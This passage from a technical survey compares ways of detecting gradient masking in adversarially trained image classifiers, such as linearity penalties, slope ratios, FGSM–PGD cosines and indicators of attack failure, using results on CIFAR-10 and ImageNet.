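| Linearity | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

Around the deer, the surfaces were jagged for both adversarially trained networks and smooth for both networks trained on linearity. But the strongest attack fooled one of the networks with a smooth surface on nearly every image. A weaker attack already reduced that network's accuracy to 1.80%, so it was not masking its gradients much. The one-step search used in its training was probably too weak to find the largest gap, so training lowered the gap that the search found and left larger ones elsewhere in the box.

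On ImageNet, the full LLR method with two search steps kept 47.0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where LLR with ten steps kept 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and was much less accurate on unaltered images.

A newer penalty avoids the search altogether. Teymourian and colleagues describe Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024. It picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box and a third point $x_c$ between them, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x_a$ to $x_b$, and penalizes

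$$\left|L(x_c) - (1 - \alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\right|^2$$

This takes three forward passes. According to Teymourian and colleagues, it mitigates catastrophic overfitting even with large budgets and long training runs. But if it were used to measure a finished classifier, it would have the same weakness as a plot with random axes. When $b$ is an average over 3,072 pixel changes, the term $2b^2$ adds 2 to γ but on average only about 0.00007 to the gap between three random points.

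### Comparing slopes and directions

γ describes the worst point in the box. A simpler test takes a single step and checks whether the loss rises as predicted. In 2021, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, proposed the ratio

$$S(x) = \frac{\eta\,\|g\|_1}{L(x + \eta\,\text{sign}(g)) - L(x)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. They printed the ratio for one image beside each of five loss plots:

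| Model | Loss | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | – | −0.002 |
| Defensive distillation | Cross-entropy | 0.000 |
| Defensive distillation | Logits | 1.003 |
| Ordinary training | – | 0.260 |
| Adversarial training | – | 1.188 |

The k-winners-take-all network's loss fell by about 500 times the predicted rise, as we would expect if a jump in the loss were much larger than the change due to the slope. The ordinary network's loss rose almost four times as much as predicted, which helps the attacker.

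The paper treats any ratio of 1 or more as the ideal case, but a large ratio means the loss rose much less than the gradient predicted. In the three-input example, a step of size 1 gives $S = e^{100}$ because the loss hardly rises. The step must also be long enough to leave the region where the gradient approximates the loss well. In the same example, a step of 0.01 gives a ratio of 1.01.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* tests five measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. It begins by moving each image along its gradient and plotting the mean and standard deviation of the loss at each distance. In networks with masked gradients, the mean rises sharply near the images and then falls rapidly, so the bump seen in plots of single images also appears in the average.

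Two of the five measures worked best. One is the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine between the perturbations from consecutive PGD steps. The relative error of a linear prediction of the top logit and the length of the gradient also did fairly well. These are some of the results at 8/255:

| Network | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | FGSM–PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linear error | Gradient length |
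|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.020 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.397 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 | 0.101 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.021 |
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.068 |

(Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates during ordinary training. Feature Scatter is a published defense.)

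Gradient length does not distinguish the Feature Scatter network from the PGD-trained one, because its gradients are just as short. Both cosines distinguish these two networks, but neither distinguishes the collapsed network from an ordinarily trained one. PGD fools the ordinarily trained network even though its cosines are low, so the measures are informative only about a network that appears robust.

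The fifth measure compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary, found by an attack called DeepFool. It did worst. For a budget of 16/255, it scored a network trained on FGSM at 0.79 and one trained on PGD at 0.81, although AutoAttack reduced the first network's accuracy to zero and the second's to 33%. The paper suggests that DeepFool may not work equally well on every network, and that the comparison is unfair to robust networks because their boundaries are further away.

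The paper ranked the measures by their correlation with two differences in accuracy, FGSM minus PGD and FGSM minus AutoAttack. This favours measures that compare FGSM with PGD. The values also depend on the architecture, so each value must be compared with one from a robust network of the same architecture.

### The loss along an attack's path

An attack can record the loss at every step with almost no extra computation. The recorded values form a one-dimensional loss plot along the attack's path, which bends wherever the attack changes direction. Pintor and colleagues developed automatic checks called indicators of attack failure, several of which use this path.

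One indicator, silent success, triggers when the attack's path contains a misclassified input but the attack returns a correctly classified one. Another, incomplete optimization, detects attacks that stopped too early. It rescales the losses on the path to between 0 and 1, replaces each with the best value so far, and triggers if the curve still improves by more than 1% over the last few steps. An early version of the set also measured how much the loss moved in the wrong direction and counted the steps with a zero gradient.

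For three defenses, the indicators pointed to different repairs:

| Defense | Problem on the path | Repair | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Silent success and an oscillating loss | Return the best point; average gradients over 100 neighbours | 58.2% → 6.4% |
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradient at 97% of points | Use the logits | 94.2% → 0.4% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Loss still improving at the end | Take more and longer steps | 38.0% → 9.0% |

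Returning the best point accounts for the first 22 points of the drop for k-winners-take-all. The oscillation score fell only from 0.77 to 0.55, even though the repaired attack fooled the network on nearly every image. An uneven path therefore justifies inspecting an attack but doesn't prove that it failed.

A smooth path can also mislead, because a run stuck at a low maximum, like many of those around the CLP classifier's digits, still passes the convergence check.

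One indicator uses the loss at random points around the image instead of along the path, and triggers if the average relative change exceeds 10%. Over ten images, the average change was 41% for a k-winners-take-all network, 2% for an ordinary one and 0.06% for an adversarially trained one. It was zero for a distilled network because a saturated loss does not change between nearby points, so the set of indicators includes a separate check for zero gradients.

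In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) combined a loss plot with statistics from the attack's path. They trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and receives a reward if the guess is right. One such network kept 55.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 5.00% for an ordinary network.

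Around one image, the reinforcement-trained network's loss varied over a smaller range, which Zou and colleagues read as a flatter surface. But over the whole data set, its gradients were only about 10% shorter, which can hardly explain a difference of 51 points. The gradients along the attack's path were more informative. The cosine between gradients at consecutive steps stayed near 0.8 for the ordinary network but fell to about −0.2 for the reinforcement-trained one, so the attack kept partly undoing its previous step. The reinforcement-trained network's gradients also became much shorter during the attack, about 0.1 compared with 0.6.

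PGD examples computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, so the direct attack had missed errors that existed. This also happened when adversarial training was added. That network kept 48.63% accuracy under direct PGD but only 22.56% under examples from an adversarially trained network without reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent benefit therefore comes from masking, although Zou and colleagues present the disrupted gradients as a second layer of defense.

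Their ordinary network had a cosine of 0.8, compared with the 0.04 in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The networks, attacks and exact definitions all differed, so a value from one study cannot be used as a threshold in another.

### What the measures cost

A gradient takes roughly two to three times as much computation as a forward pass, so a researcher could measure γ at 10 to 20 images with the computation needed for one 41 × 41 plot.

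| Method | Computation per image | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss plot, 41 × 41 | 1,681 forward passes | The shape of the surface in one slice |
| Slope ratio $S$ | 1 gradient, 1 forward pass | Whether one step raises the loss as predicted |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | About 10 gradients | Whether the first gradient predicts the end of a longer search |
| γ | About 50 gradients | The largest gap found in any direction |
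| Loss along the path | Almost nothing beyond the attack | Whether the attack was still improving |

None of these numbers shows the shape of the surface. A γ of 2 could come from a narrow spike, a broad hill or a series of jumps, which require different attacks. One way to combine the methods is to compute γ for each test image and then plot the loss around images with low, typical and high values. One axis of each plot can run from the image through the point where the search found the largest gap.

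### Weaknesses they share with plots

Nobody can compute γ exactly, because the maximum covers the whole box. Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 gradient steps, so each measured value is a lower bound. Masking can defeat this search as it defeats an attack. Where the linear prediction is below the loss, the search follows

$$\nabla_x L(x + \delta) - \nabla_x L(x)$$

and where it is above, the search follows the reverse. At the image itself this difference is zero, so the search has to start from a random point, as it does in LLR training.

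Even a random start can fail. In the three-input example, about one in six random starts leads a search with small steps to a gap of 0.5 instead of 2.5. On a staircase whose steps all slope at −1 while the loss rises overall at a rate of 2, the gap grows three times as fast as the distance from the image, but the two gradients are always equal, so the search never moves. On a saturated surface, both gradients and both losses can round to zero. The measured γ is then zero, the best possible score, even though the classifier may be easy to fool.

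The inequality for cross-entropy provides a partial check on the search for γ. If any attack, including a transferred one, finds an error in the box, then $L(x) + \gamma(x)$ is at least 0.35, so a lower measured value at that image proves that the search failed. A researcher can also compute the gap directly at the input that the attack found, and keep it if it is larger than the value from the search.

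An average can also hide a small group of images with high γ. If γ is 0.05 for 950 images and 2 for the other 50, the average is about 0.15, the same as if every image had that value. Qin and colleagues also published a histogram of the test-set values. The network trained for linearity with two steps had values similar to those of a network trained on 20-step attacks, while two-step adversarial training gave much higher values. Pintor and colleagues inspect their indicators separately for each image on which the attack failed.

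Departure from linearity alone does not indicate masking. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move before a linear prediction of a network's output is off by more than 10% in size or direction. They tested seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Along random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 of one pixel level on the 0–255 scale. Along the direction to which the encoder was most sensitive, the median was at most 0.0066 of a level for four of the seven encoders.

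Common budgets allow changes of four or eight levels, so the linear prediction can fail well inside the box even in an undefended network. These figures describe the features, not the loss, but they are a reason to measure an undefended network alongside the defended one.

A defense can pass several tests and still mask its gradients. Many papers use the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed as a checklist, and report that a defense does not mask its gradients if it shows none of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that PNI, a defense that adds learned noise inside the network, showed none of the five signs, but attacks that averaged the gradient over its random choices still removed most of its advantage. Pintor and colleagues similarly warn that if none of their own indicators triggers,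 the attacks have run properly and failed, but a better attack may still succeed.
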